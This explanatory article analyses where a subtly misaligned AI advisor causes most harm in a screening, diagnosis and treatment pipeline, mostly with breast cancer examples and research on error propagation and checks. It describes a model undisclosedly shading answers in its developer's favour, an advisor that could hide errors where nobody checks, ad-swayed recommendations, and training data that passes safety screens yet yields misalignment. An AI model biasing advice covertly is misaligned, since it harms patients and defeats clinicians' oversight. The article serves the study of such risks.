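# Where a Subtly Misaligned Advisor Does Most Harm in a Multi-Stage Decision Pipeline

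## What is a subtly misaligned advisor, and what is a decision pipeline?

A decision pipeline is a series of decisions in which each stage determines who or what reaches the next. An employer sifts applications, interviews selected applicants and hires a few of them. A health service screens many apparently healthy people, diagnoses those whom the screening flags, and treats those who are ill. AI systems can now offer advice at any stage. Here, an *advisor* is a system that recommends a decision, which a person or a later step then accepts, changes or rejects. An advisor is *subtly misaligned* when its recommendations systematically depart from what its user wants, in ways too small or too plausible to stand out in any single case.

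The same amount of bias can do very different amounts of damage at different stages, because some mistakes can be corrected at later stages and others are never visible there. Experts have limited time for checking, so a hospital that relies on such advisors has to know which stages they should focus on.

### One patient, three stages

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The mammogram is used for *screening*, which means deciding whom to examine further. An advisor scores her images for signs of cancer, and the clinic recalls every woman who scores 40 or more. But the advisor scores faint abnormalities in dense breast tissue slightly too low, so she gets a 38 instead of an accurate 41, and the clinic sends her a letter saying that all is well. A doctor who looked up the 38 afterwards would probably not find it strange.

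Now suppose the clinic does recall her for *diagnosis*, which means deciding what is wrong. New images show a small lump, and a second advisor suggests either a biopsy (taking a tissue sample) now or another scan in six months. Careful doctors choose either one, depending on the lump, but this advisor leans toward waiting.

If a biopsy finds cancer, *treatment* means deciding what to do about it, and a third advisor ranks the options. Guidelines allow several drugs for her tumour, and the advisor tends to rank one manufacturer's product first. She may do equally well on it, or she may suffer side effects that another drug would not have caused.

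Gale (2022), in *Diagnosis*, describes medical care as four steps, each dependent on the one before: diagnosis, treatment plan, treatment, and a review of the outcome. A wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong plan, and a doctor can carry out that plan perfectly and still harm the patient. Screening adds a step before diagnosis.

### Error, bias and misalignment

A score of 38 instead of 41 could come about in quite different ways.

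The low score could be *random error*, in which case another image taken a minute later might score 44. Random errors scatter in both directions. *Systematic bias* has a consistent direction. The advisor repeatedly scores this kind of tissue low, because of the data it learned from or because its developers gave it a badly chosen target. *Misalignment*, in the strict sense, means that the system pursues something other than what its user wants. An example would be an advisor that had come to favour keeping recall numbers down, regardless of how many tumours it missed.

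Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard piece of statistics to split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the advisor's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely single answers spread around that average. Say the scores for our patient typically stray 6 points either way, which gives a variance of 36, and also sit 3 points too low on average, which gives a squared bias of 9. The total is 45, most of it scatter. Average nine independent readings and the variance drops to 4, while the 9 stays exactly where it was. Hägele and colleagues saw the same thing in a real model. They put each question in a set of hard science problems to OpenAI's o4-mini 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance shrank in proportion to the size of the group and bias did not move. So a clinic that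 asks the same advisor several times and takes the average gets steadier advice with the same lean in it. (Strictly, bias here belongs to one question. A lean is a bias that points the same way across many.)

An advisor can pick up a bias from its training data without anyone noticing. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, are less accurate for some racial groups than for others. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites their skewed readings as one way measurement error can enter the medical records that developers use to train AI. An advisor that learns accurately from such records can still be wrong about the patients.

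A badly chosen prediction target can have a similar effect. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial system that picked out patients for extra help, a step much like screening. Its developers had trained it to predict health care costs as a proxy for illness, and by some measures of accuracy cost had looked like a good one. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them and the system underestimated their need. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls the use of a biased proxy for the intended target label bias. The study covered a single algorithm at a single academic medical center,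 as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems.

The evidence for misalignment in the strict sense is thinner. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, describes one small instance. Anthropic's model Claude gave lower odds that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect, and the model did not disclose this bias. It looks like loyalty to Anthropic, but it might also have a more ordinary cause, such as more favorable writing about Anthropic in the training data. We can't tell which from the answers alone.

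Some cases are borderline. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large Chinese public hospital, in which some patients got access to a chatbot before seeing the doctor. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of legal liability. A company takes a risk if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. This explanation is an inference, though OpenAI's published guidelines do list protecting the company from legal harm among their objectives. If it is right, the chatbot did roughly what its developers intended, which was slightly different from what a patient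 or a hospital would ask for.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers meant to ask for. The cost-predicting algorithm's bias falls almost wholly under the second gap, since the algorithm did what it was trained to do. A model that had picked up an aim of its own during training would fall under the first. The doctor reading the screen can't tell the two apart, because either could produce the same 38. The definition of "subtly misaligned" at the start is therefore based on behaviour and covers both. The cause still matters for repairing the system, and it affects where the errors fall. Bad data leads to errors wherever the data are bad, whereas a model that biases its advice on purpose could place them where nobody is checking.

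Some evidence suggests we shouldn't worry too much about consistent leans. In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, the longer models reasoned, the more their failures came from scatter rather than bias, and larger models did not reliably become more consistent on hard questions. They conclude that advanced AI may fail more like an industrial accident than like an agent pursuing the wrong goal. But they tested models from 2025 on tasks with a clear right answer, where they saw no meaningful mistake in the objective itself. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect bias from that error to dominate as models improve. Medicine uses many stand-in objectives, so their findings are less reassuring here.

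### What makes a lean subtle

An advisor's bias is easiest to miss when each recommendation is defensible on its own. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the ad and in 47.6% with it. The shift was often among options that were all clinically appropriate, and the ads did not clearly push the models toward plainly inferior drugs. Of the free-text answers the team checked for mentions of the ad, only 29.9% had one. The study did not examine whether the shift would have changed any prescriptions or harmed anyone.

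Detecting such a lean requires many cases and something to compare them with. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes an earlier experiment that had both. The researchers copied 1,000 emergency cases 32 times each, changed only the patient's social and demographic background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. The models suggested advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income ones. Because "no further testing" is sound advice for many emergency patients, it looks suspicious only when compared with the advice for the same case with a different income.

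Hospitals normally cannot compare decisions across 32 copies of their patients. Even with a fair comparison group, they would need many cases to detect the advisor's influence. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one in the advertising experiment requires about 240 independent cases with the influence and 240 without. If the influence changes how often an option is chosen only from 35% to 37%, it requires about 9,000 of each.

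High average accuracy also hides a bias when the harm falls on a subset of cases. Suppose an advisor is right for 75% of patients in a group that makes up 4% of the total, and for 95% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, less than a point below the 95% it would have without the problem. Specialists call this hidden stratification, and *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that such gaps can exceed 20%. Testing each subgroup separately would help, but *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* explains that these failures are hard to detect because the affected groups are rare and nobody knows in advance which they are.

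### Terms for errors and checks

The examples below stay mostly with breast cancer, and the numbers in them are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False negative | The advisor passes over a real case | A mammogram shows an early tumour and the advisor scores it as normal |
| False positive | The advisor flags a healthy case | A harmless cyst leads to a recall |
| Omission | Harm from leaving out a needed action | A woman with a tumour never gets a biopsy |
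| Commission | Harm from taking a wrong action | A surgeon removes healthy tissue |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence | A radiologist notices a shadow, sees the "normal" score and lets the shadow go |
| Downstream check | Any later step that could notice and correct an earlier error, whether or not anyone designed it to | A biopsy finds no cancer after a false alarm, and the surgeon cancels the operation |
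| Adoption rate | The share of wrong recommendations that the person advised follows | Doctors follow 30 of 100 wrong suggestions |
| Interception rate | The share of errors made at a stage that someone catches before they reach the patient | Pharmacists and nurses stop 40 of 100 wrong prescriptions |
| Correlated failure | Two checks miss the same errors because they share information, assumptions or an advisor | Two radiologists read the same image with the same AI score beside it |
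| Oversight budget | The fixed amount of expert reviewing time to divide among the stages | A senior radiologist has ten hours a week for audits |

A false negative is a mistake about what is true of the patient. It often causes an omission, which is a failure to act, but an omission can also happen without one. For example, a doctor can diagnose a cancer correctly and still, on an advisor's suggestion, leave out a drug that the patient needed. A false positive does its worst harm only if nobody stops the process before the operation. The final damage therefore depends on the adoption rate and the interception rate as well as on the advice.

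### Why the problem is a practical one

A hospital that buys an advisor relies partly on the developer to keep harmful data out of its training. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in October 2026, found that training data can pass a safety screen similar to those the company uses in production and still make a model misaligned. The model was a small research model that Anthropic never deployed, the test was deliberately one-sided, and data screening is only one of several defences. The result is not evidence that any medical product has become misaligned this way, but it does mean that a developer could screen its data in good faith, find nothing, and still ship a subtly misaligned model.

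More ordinary leans already reach patients. In the Chinese trial, access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included diagnostic testing by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access had used it. The doctors could have acted as a downstream check, but their decisions still moved in the chatbot's direction. It is unclear whether this hurt anyone. Antibiotics are known to be overused, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been needed, and Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off on balance.

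### Why medicine, and where the simple picture fails

That trial also shows why so much of the evidence comes from medicine. Hospitals record who came, which tests the doctor ordered and what the doctor prescribed, so researchers can follow a piece of advice from one stage to the next. Later findings often expose earlier mistakes, as when a biopsy contradicts a scan or a tumour turns up a few months after a clear mammogram. Few other fields keep such records. But nearly all of these records concern advice that was mistaken or biased, and hardly any concern an advisor with aims of its own, so conclusions about such an advisor have to rely on models and analogy.

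Real care also doesn't always follow the three stages in order. Gale describes diagnosis as a loop in which the clinician gathers information, lists possible diseases, tests those possibilities, and gathers more information if nothing fits. A failed treatment can reopen the diagnosis. A woman who finds a lump herself skips screening and goes straight to diagnosis, however the screening advisor leans, and an emergency team may have to treat a patient before it knows what is wrong. One advisor can also act on several stages at once, as the chatbot did with testing and prescribing.

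Loops make it possible to correct a stage's mistake, but only for patients who are still in care. The woman with the score of 38 has gone home, so unless she notices something herself, no one will have another chance to find her tumour until her next routine mammogram.

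## How does biased advice at one stage become harm at the end?

A score of 38 instead of 41 hurts nobody by itself. For harm to follow, the woman has to have a tumour, the clinic has to go by the score, every later chance of finding the tumour has to fail, and the delay has to leave her worse off. Take away any one of these and the bias costs her nothing. So the expected harm from a biased stage is a product:

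harm = N × e × a × u × L

The harm is N × e × a × u × L, where N is the number of cases that receive the advice, e is the share of cases where bias makes the advice wrong, a is the share of wrong advice that is adopted, u is the share of adopted errors that later checks miss, and L is the average loss from each missed error. Suppose an advisor assesses 500 women with tumours, and its bias makes the advice wrong for 4% of them. Radiologists follow 80% of the wrong advice, later checks miss half of the resulting errors, and each missed error shortens a patient's life by two years on average. The harm is 500 × 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 16 years of life lost.

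Because the factors multiply, a subtle bias can do more harm than a crude one. Plausible advice is more likely to be followed and its errors are harder to catch, which raises both a and u. An advisor that gave absurd advice ten times as often as another gave subtly biased advice could still do less harm if doctors ignored nearly all of it.

In theory, adding later checks lowers u quickly. If the checks are independent, meaning that a miss at one doesn't make a miss at the next more likely, u is the product of their miss rates. A second radiologist who misses 50% of the errors and a nurse who misses 60% would together let through 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Real checks often rely on the same scan or advisor, and then more errors get through than this calculation suggests.

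### Ten thousand people

This example uses invented numbers to combine the three stages. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill. Screening finds 90% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy. Diagnosis is right for 95% of the ill people who reach it and 95% of the healthy ones. Of the ill people with a correct diagnosis, 95% get the right treatment. About 81 of the 100 ill people therefore get the right treatment (100 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81.2).

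We next bias the advice at one stage at a time, which lowers that stage's success rate with ill people by 10 percentage points. We assume for now that everyone follows the advice and nobody checks it.

| Stage with the bias | Success with the ill | Ill people who end well | Loss according to the formula (N × e × L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | unchanged | 81.2 | 0 |
| Screening | 80% instead of 90% | 72.2 | 100 × 0.10 × 0.9025 = 9.03 |
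| Diagnosis | 85% instead of 95% | 72.7 | 90 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 8.55 |
| Treatment | 85% instead of 95% | 72.7 | 85.5 × 0.10 × 1 = 8.55 |

The total harm hardly depends on which stage has the biased advisor, even though later stages depend on earlier ones. A biased screening advisor reaches all 100 ill people, but each extra miss loses about 0.9 of a good outcome, because roughly one in ten of those people would have received a wrong diagnosis or treatment anyway. A biased treatment advisor reaches 85.5 ill people, and each error loses a whole good outcome. Later bias therefore affects fewer people but does more harm per error, and these two effects nearly cancel. Bias at screening is slightly worse because a 10-point drop is a larger fraction of screening's 90% success rate than of treatment's 95%.

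If one stage is more dangerous in practice, the difference must come from checks, volume, adoption or severity, which this version leaves out or holds equal. If nothing catches a false all-clear, but a second opinion catches 60% of the wrong diagnoses and a pharmacist catches 40% of the wrong treatments, the losses become 9.0 at screening, 3.4 at diagnosis and 5.1 at treatment. The loss at diagnosis drops to 1.7 if doctors also follow only half of the wrong diagnostic suggestions. Severity can change the ranking again. If two out of three missed tumours are found at the next mammogram while they are still curable, the screening loss falls to 3.0, and treatment becomes the worst place for the bias.

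### False alarms work differently

So far the bias has only affected the ill. In the unbiased pipeline, screening also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Diagnosis clears 95% of those and wrongly diagnoses the other 49.5 with the disease.

If the screening advisor leans toward flagging and clears 80% of healthy people instead of 90%, an extra 990 healthy people go on to diagnosis. Diagnosis still clears 95% of them, which leaves 49.5 extra false diagnoses. The same 10-point lean at diagnosis affects only 990 healthy people, but it adds 99 false diagnoses because no later stage checks them before treatment. Without any bias, 37% of the people diagnosed are healthy. That share rises to 54% with the lean at screening and 63% with the lean at diagnosis.

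A lean at screening exposes ten times as many healthy people to the bias as a lean at diagnosis, but diagnosis lets only one in twenty of the resulting errors through, so the screening lean does half as much damage. This result depends on how accurate diagnosis is. If it cleared only 90% of the healthy people sent to it, perhaps because doctors gave too much weight to the screening result, the two leans would do equal damage. The roughly 940 extra people whom diagnosis clears will still have had a worrying letter and more tests, possibly including a biopsy.

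The direction of an advisor's bias matters more here than any of the particular numbers, because a flagged case is examined again while a cleared case leaves the pipeline. A false alarm at screening leads straight to the test that can correct it, so u is 0.05 in the example. A false all-clear removes the patient from every later test, so u is 1 unless she comes back for some other reason. For a bias of the same size at the same stage, errors in one direction can therefore be twenty times as likely to go uncorrected as errors in the other. To judge a biased advisor, a hospital needs to know the direction of its bias as well as the stage at which it is used.

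### Can a later stage repair an earlier one?

The formal theory of bias in pipelines comes mostly from research on fairness in selection, with hiring as the usual example. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017) asked whether a later decision can correct an earlier unfair one. They studied two stages, such as interviewing and hiring, and looked only at applicants who are truly qualified. If qualified minority applicants pass the first stage 1 + ε times as often as qualified majority applicants, and the second 1 + δ times as often, the factors multiply as the success rates did for the 10,000 people, and the minority applicants get through the whole pipeline (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as often.

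It follows that a correction has the same average effect on hiring at either stage. In their example, 100 people apply, ten of them from a minority, and the company interviews 20 and hires two. With equal treatment throughout, the minority can expect 0.2 of the two jobs. If the company triples their relative chances at the interview stage, on average five of them get interviews and 0.5 get jobs. If it does so at the hiring stage instead, on average only two get interviews, but 0.5 still get jobs. A bias at one stage and an equal and opposite bias at the other cancel out, whichever comes first.

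Diagnosis can cancel out biased screening only while enough people remain in the pipeline. Bower and colleagues point out that if only one or two minority applicants get interviews, the result may still be unfair even if the second stage hires all of them. Their proof also assumes that the first stage selects for the quality that counts at the end, which isn't the case when interviews go to people with well-written CVs.

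In medicine, screening that is biased against flagging people limits how many the later stages can save. With this bias, 80 of the 100 ill people reach diagnosis, so even perfect diagnosis and treatment would save only 80, fewer than the 81.2 that the ordinary, imperfect pipeline saved before the bias. A bias toward flagging has no such limit, because a doctor can still examine everyone it affects.

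A harder problem arises when a later stage compares people with each other. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) defines fairness as similar people having similar chances, and shows that two stages can each meet this standard and still combine into a whole that is arbitrarily unfair. In the paper's example, the first stage divides everyone into teams and picks one team at random, so each person has the same chance of selection. The second stage gives every member of the picked team the same score, which is 1 if the team is red and 0 otherwise. Each stage treats the people it compares equally, but only members of the red team can ever score 1, even if people on other teams are just as able.

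In their more realistic version, a company promotes the best performer on each team. If it tends to put minority employees on teams with a more qualified colleague, those employees will rarely be promoted. The company might do this out of malice, or to give each of them a mentor. Dwork and colleagues show that naive auditing does not uncover the pattern, and that the design of one stage has to take the other into account.

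In medicine, the theorem matters more where treatment is scarce. A radiologist can judge a lump without ranking the woman against others, and unfairness builds up only gradually over repeated decisions that each stand alone. But an advisor might sort patients onto several surgical waiting lists, each run strictly by need. If it tends to put one kind of patient on lists full of sicker people, those patients will wait longer, and an inspector who looks at any single list will find nothing wrong.

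One response would be to require fairness at every stage, but this can lower precision, the share of selected candidates who were good choices. In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) simulated two-stage selection on three standard datasets. They compared the best selection that was fair at both stages with the best that was fair only at the end. Requiring fairness only at the end gave up to 1.6 times the precision, so requiring it at both stages reduced precision by up to 37.5%. (The paper gives this reduction as 60%, which is the size of the gain rather than the loss.) They also proved that the ratio of the two precisions can never exceed 1 divided by the share of candidates finally selected, so it is at most 3.33 for a process that selects 30%.

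However, when only the final result had to be fair, the groups' chances of passing the first stage differed by as much as 60 percentage points. The model also assumes that the decision-maker knows all the relevant probabilities exactly, and no hospital does. Still, a pipeline can produce a fair result without each part being fair, provided that a later stage has the information and the candidates to compensate. Diagnosis can therefore compensate for an over-cautious screening advisor, but not for one that misses tumours, because those patients are never sent on for diagnosis.

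### Early errors and late errors

Because the theory treats the later stages as fixed success rates, it can't predict whether a doctor or a machine that receives a wrong answer will build on it or detect it. Planting errors in real care to find out would be unethical, so researchers have mostly planted them in AI workflows, where several AI models (or copies of one), called agents, work in sequence and each receives the previous one's output.

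Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated medical consultations in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. An AI doctor questioned a simulated patient for ten turns and could then consult a simulated specialist for up to five more. At a point when the doctor's working diagnosis was shifting, the researchers inserted a hint toward the wrong area of medicine. Without a hint, the doctor got 60% of the diagnoses right. A wrong hint during the conversation with the patient reduced that to 32%. During the conversation with the specialist, a wrong hint reduced it to 40%, or to 48% if the hint came with reasons. Liu and colleagues describe the specialist phase as more fragile, but accuracy fell further in the patient phase. With 25 cases, the phases differ by only two to four patients, so the difference may well be chance.

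Outside medicine, two papers with almost the same title report conflicting evidence on whether early or late errors do more harm. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that when computing and memory faults were injected into a model called Phi as it wrote out answers to maths and coding problems, the answers recovered less often from faults near the beginning than from later ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports the opposite for wrong numbers planted in worked maths solutions. A wrong number at the last of four steps lowered accuracy by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for one at the second step.

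These results are probably compatible. An early error leaves more steps that can build on it but also more that can correct it, and which effect is larger depends on the task. A fault in the first few words can settle how the model approaches the whole problem, and nothing afterwards prompts it to start again. The model can recover from a wrong number in step two, because it still has the original question and can redo the sum, whereas a wrong number in the last step becomes the answer. Earlier errors are therefore not always worse, and we can't assume that they are in medicine. In the formula, moving an error to a different step changes both u and L, and can change them in opposite directions.

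### What lets a later stage recover

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) show most clearly what gives a later stage a real chance to correct an earlier error. They split hard arithmetic problems among four stages, which extracted the information, set up the calculation, computed it and formatted the answer. They planted a wrong result at the first stage and varied only how many of the later stages could see the original problem.

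When each later stage received only the previous stage's output, the four AI models tested kept 37%, 29%, 23% and 67% of the accuracy they had without the fault. When all three later stages also received the original problem, the models kept 69%, 71%, 71% and 96%. The last model in each list, Llama, was so poor at the task that the fault had no detectable effect on its accuracy in either condition, so the conclusion rests on the other three. On the model studied most closely, all of the improvement came from giving the problem to the stage directly after the fault. On two of the models, adding an inspector that wasn't given the problem changed no answers.

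Stages in a clinic differ in whether they can catch an earlier error. The radiologist who examines a recalled woman takes new images, and so has evidence that doesn't depend on the screening score. A doctor who chooses a drug for a diagnosis already on file may have little reason to reopen the scans, and without them can't see that the diagnosis is wrong.

Errors can also get harder to detect as later stages rework them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a four-agent pipeline that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false figures just after the researcher's stage. An AI judge without access to the filings spotted 72.0% of them at that point, but only 50.9% in the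 final report. By then, a wrong cost figure might have become a growth rate and then part of a sentence about supply chains. A suspicious lab value could plausibly become harder to spot in the same way as it turns into a diagnosis and then into one line of a referral letter.

They then added automatic checks against reference figures. Without checks, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. One check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, whereas checks at every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the final check could only flag errors, while the handoff checks passed corrections to the next agent, which explains part of the difference.

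The same experiment tests the product rule for u. The three handoff checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. If the checks were independent, 10.6% would have slipped past all three, but 23.1% did. The second and third checks together caught only another 1.5% of the false figures, so they were mostly finding errors that the first had already found. Fewer false figures survived than slipped past the checks, presumably because some dropped out of the text on their own. Multiplying miss rates is therefore likely to overestimate the safety of a real pipeline.

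### The ASCENT benchmark

The most alarming clinical numbers come from *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that splits questions from US medical licensing exams into steps. The steps follow the order of a patient's record, from history to physical examination to lab results and imaging. At each step, the AI model must name the disorders it suspects so far. Physicians wrote or revised the correct answers.

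OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.72 out of 1 when each step came with the correct answers to the previous steps, but only 0.10 when it had to continue from its own answers. It recovered in none of 275 cases in which it went wrong. Choi and colleagues conclude that error propagation is a fundamental obstacle to clinical use.

Those numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The score had already fallen from 0.66 to 0.14 at the first step, which has no earlier answer to inherit, so something other than inherited error must explain much of the collapse. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. The test set is 305 single steps cut from roughly 124 exam questions, so dozens of the 275 must have been final steps, with no later step in which to recover.

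Another test in the same paper had a very different result. In 75 cases, Choi and colleagues replaced the most recent correct answer with a faulty one and left the rest of the record alone. This lowered o3-mini's score by at most 0.05. The model was hard to mislead when it had the findings and only one answer among them was faulty.

Choi and colleagues repeated this with a smaller model they had trained on ASCENT, and here the kind of fault made a big difference. The model scored 0.63 after an unrelated diagnosis but only 0.15 after one that was too vague. They suggest that the model could discard an answer that plainly contradicted the findings, whereas a vague answer gave it too little information. This may be the paper's most relevant result for subtle misalignment, since "probably something respiratory" looks much less wrong than an absurd disease. However, the result comes from one model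 and 75 cases, and ASCENT covers only diagnosis, not the screening before it or the treatment after it.

### One biased stage or one biased source

Most of these experiments put the error in a single place. In a hospital, the same skewed measurement or vendor's model could affect every stage. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the two situations using general-knowledge questions, three AI models and six ways of organising the agents. An error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error in material that all the agents read lowered it by 16 to 27 points. A shared source raises e at several stages, and also raises u, because the later stages that might have caught the error start from the same false information. The skewed oximeter readings described earlier could raise e and u in this way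 if a screening tool and a treatment tool both learned from them.

A planted error may behave differently from one that arises by itself. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors that arose by themselves in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and became apparent much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

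This result is weak evidence that early errors are the dangerous ones, because the study's design made it almost inevitable. The study included only runs that failed, so it left out any early error that an agent noticed and fixed. It also defined the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. Claude, an AI model, did the annotation. The finding about ignored evidence is more informative, because it shows that a later stage can have what it needs to correct an error and still not use it. A hospital therefore can't work out u just by listing who had access to the scans.

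### The missing experiment

No study seems to have placed the same biased advisor at screening, diagnosis and treatment in turn and measured patient outcomes, at least not among the AI preprints where most of this work appears.

The study with the closest design, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), tested an advisor that was meant to help. The tool, AI Consult, commented on history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment in real clinics, and errors became less common in all four. They fell by 16.0% for diagnosis and 12.7% for treatment, and by 31.5% and 18.0% in visits where the tool had raised at least one red alert about that decision. The tool therefore reduced errors more at diagnosis than at treatment. A harmful advisor might also have more influence at diagnosis, but this result doesn't show that, because clinicians may follow good advice more readily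 than bad. The study also had no screening stage to compare, because the patients had already come to a clinic.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 300 cases decision by decision and rated how much harm each AI recommendation could do. But they studied the systems' own errors, whose size and direction varied from stage to stage, as did everything else. Their cases also don't include screening.

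An experiment on simulated patients could fill the gap without endangering anyone. It would need to introduce a bias of fixed size and direction at one stage for each group of patients. Doctors would need to be free to overrule the advice, and later tests would need to be able to contradict it. For now, estimates of a, u and L have to come from separate studies of each stage, which used different diseases, advisors and ways of counting harm.

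## What happens when the advice is biased at screening?

At screening, a bias toward clearing women is harder to correct than a bias toward flagging them, because only the women whom the clinic recalls get a second test. Some missed tumours are found before the next mammogram, although the worked example above treated every false all-clear as final. Screening programmes learn what they have missed mainly by counting these tumours.

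### Tumours that surface between rounds

An *interval cancer* is a cancer that doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years, so a missed tumour can grow for that long.

In the comparison group of a large Swedish trial, described below, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that this screening found 262 cancers among 52,872 women. Another 93 were later diagnosed as interval cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Screening by two radiologists had therefore not detected about a quarter of the known cancers.

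Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that 48 of those 93 cancers (52%) were larger than 20 mm or otherwise locally advanced, compared with 18% of the cancers that screening had found. Delayed detection explains only part of that gap, because fast-growing tumours are more likely to appear between screening rounds.

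Not every interval cancer results from a mistake. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites reviews of earlier mammograms in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs. The rest had shown fainter signs or none.

Interval cancers are a slow and imprecise check on a biased advisor. At the Swedish rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women can expect about 18, of which perhaps four or five were plainly visible beforehand. If a biased advisor caused two more, the count would rise to 20, and no one could distinguish that from ordinary yearly variation.

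### False alarms, and cancers that would have done no harm

In the same comparison group, 765 of the 1,027 women the clinic recalled had no cancer. The next stage corrected those false alarms, though only after some worry and extra tests.

Because women without cancer outnumbered women with cancer by almost 150 to one, even a slight bias toward flagging would produce many more false alarms. An advisor that caused the clinic to recall an extra 1% of healthy women would add about 525 recalls to the 1,027.

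Over-flagging can also lead to *overdiagnosis*, which means finding a cancer that grows so slowly it would never have troubled the patient. Later tests can correct a false alarm about whether a cancer is there, but they can't show whether it would ever have mattered. The biopsy correctly confirms a cancer, and the woman has an operation she didn't need. The usual worry is low-grade cancer *in situ*, which has not spread into the surrounding tissue. If an advisor leans toward flagging such changes, its record will look better, because each one counts as a cancer found.

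### How radiologists respond to wrong advice

Whether a biased score does damage depends first on how often people adopt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

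| Experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare cases with right advice to cases with wrong advice, rather than the same cases with and without advice, so they don't translate directly into an adoption rate. The researchers also chose the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI.

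Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also used simulated advice, but had the same radiologists read the same images with and without it. Six radiologists judged 90 chest X-rays, half of them from people with lung cancer, and decided who needed a follow-up CT scan. The analysis left out one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. The sham AI labeled four X-rays from people with cancer as normal and eight from healthy people as abnormal.

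Without advice, the radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers. They missed 33.0% when the sham AI called the cancers normal and they believed its result would stay in the patient's file. False alarms on the eight healthy chests rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. Both effects shrank when the radiologists thought the AI result would be deleted, though only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that agreeing with an AI feels legally safer when there is a record of its result. The figures for missed cancers come from only 20 readings per condition (five radiologists and four images).

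Two more recent studies used real software. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI did not mark, the median share they caught (their sensitivity) fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second in these images.

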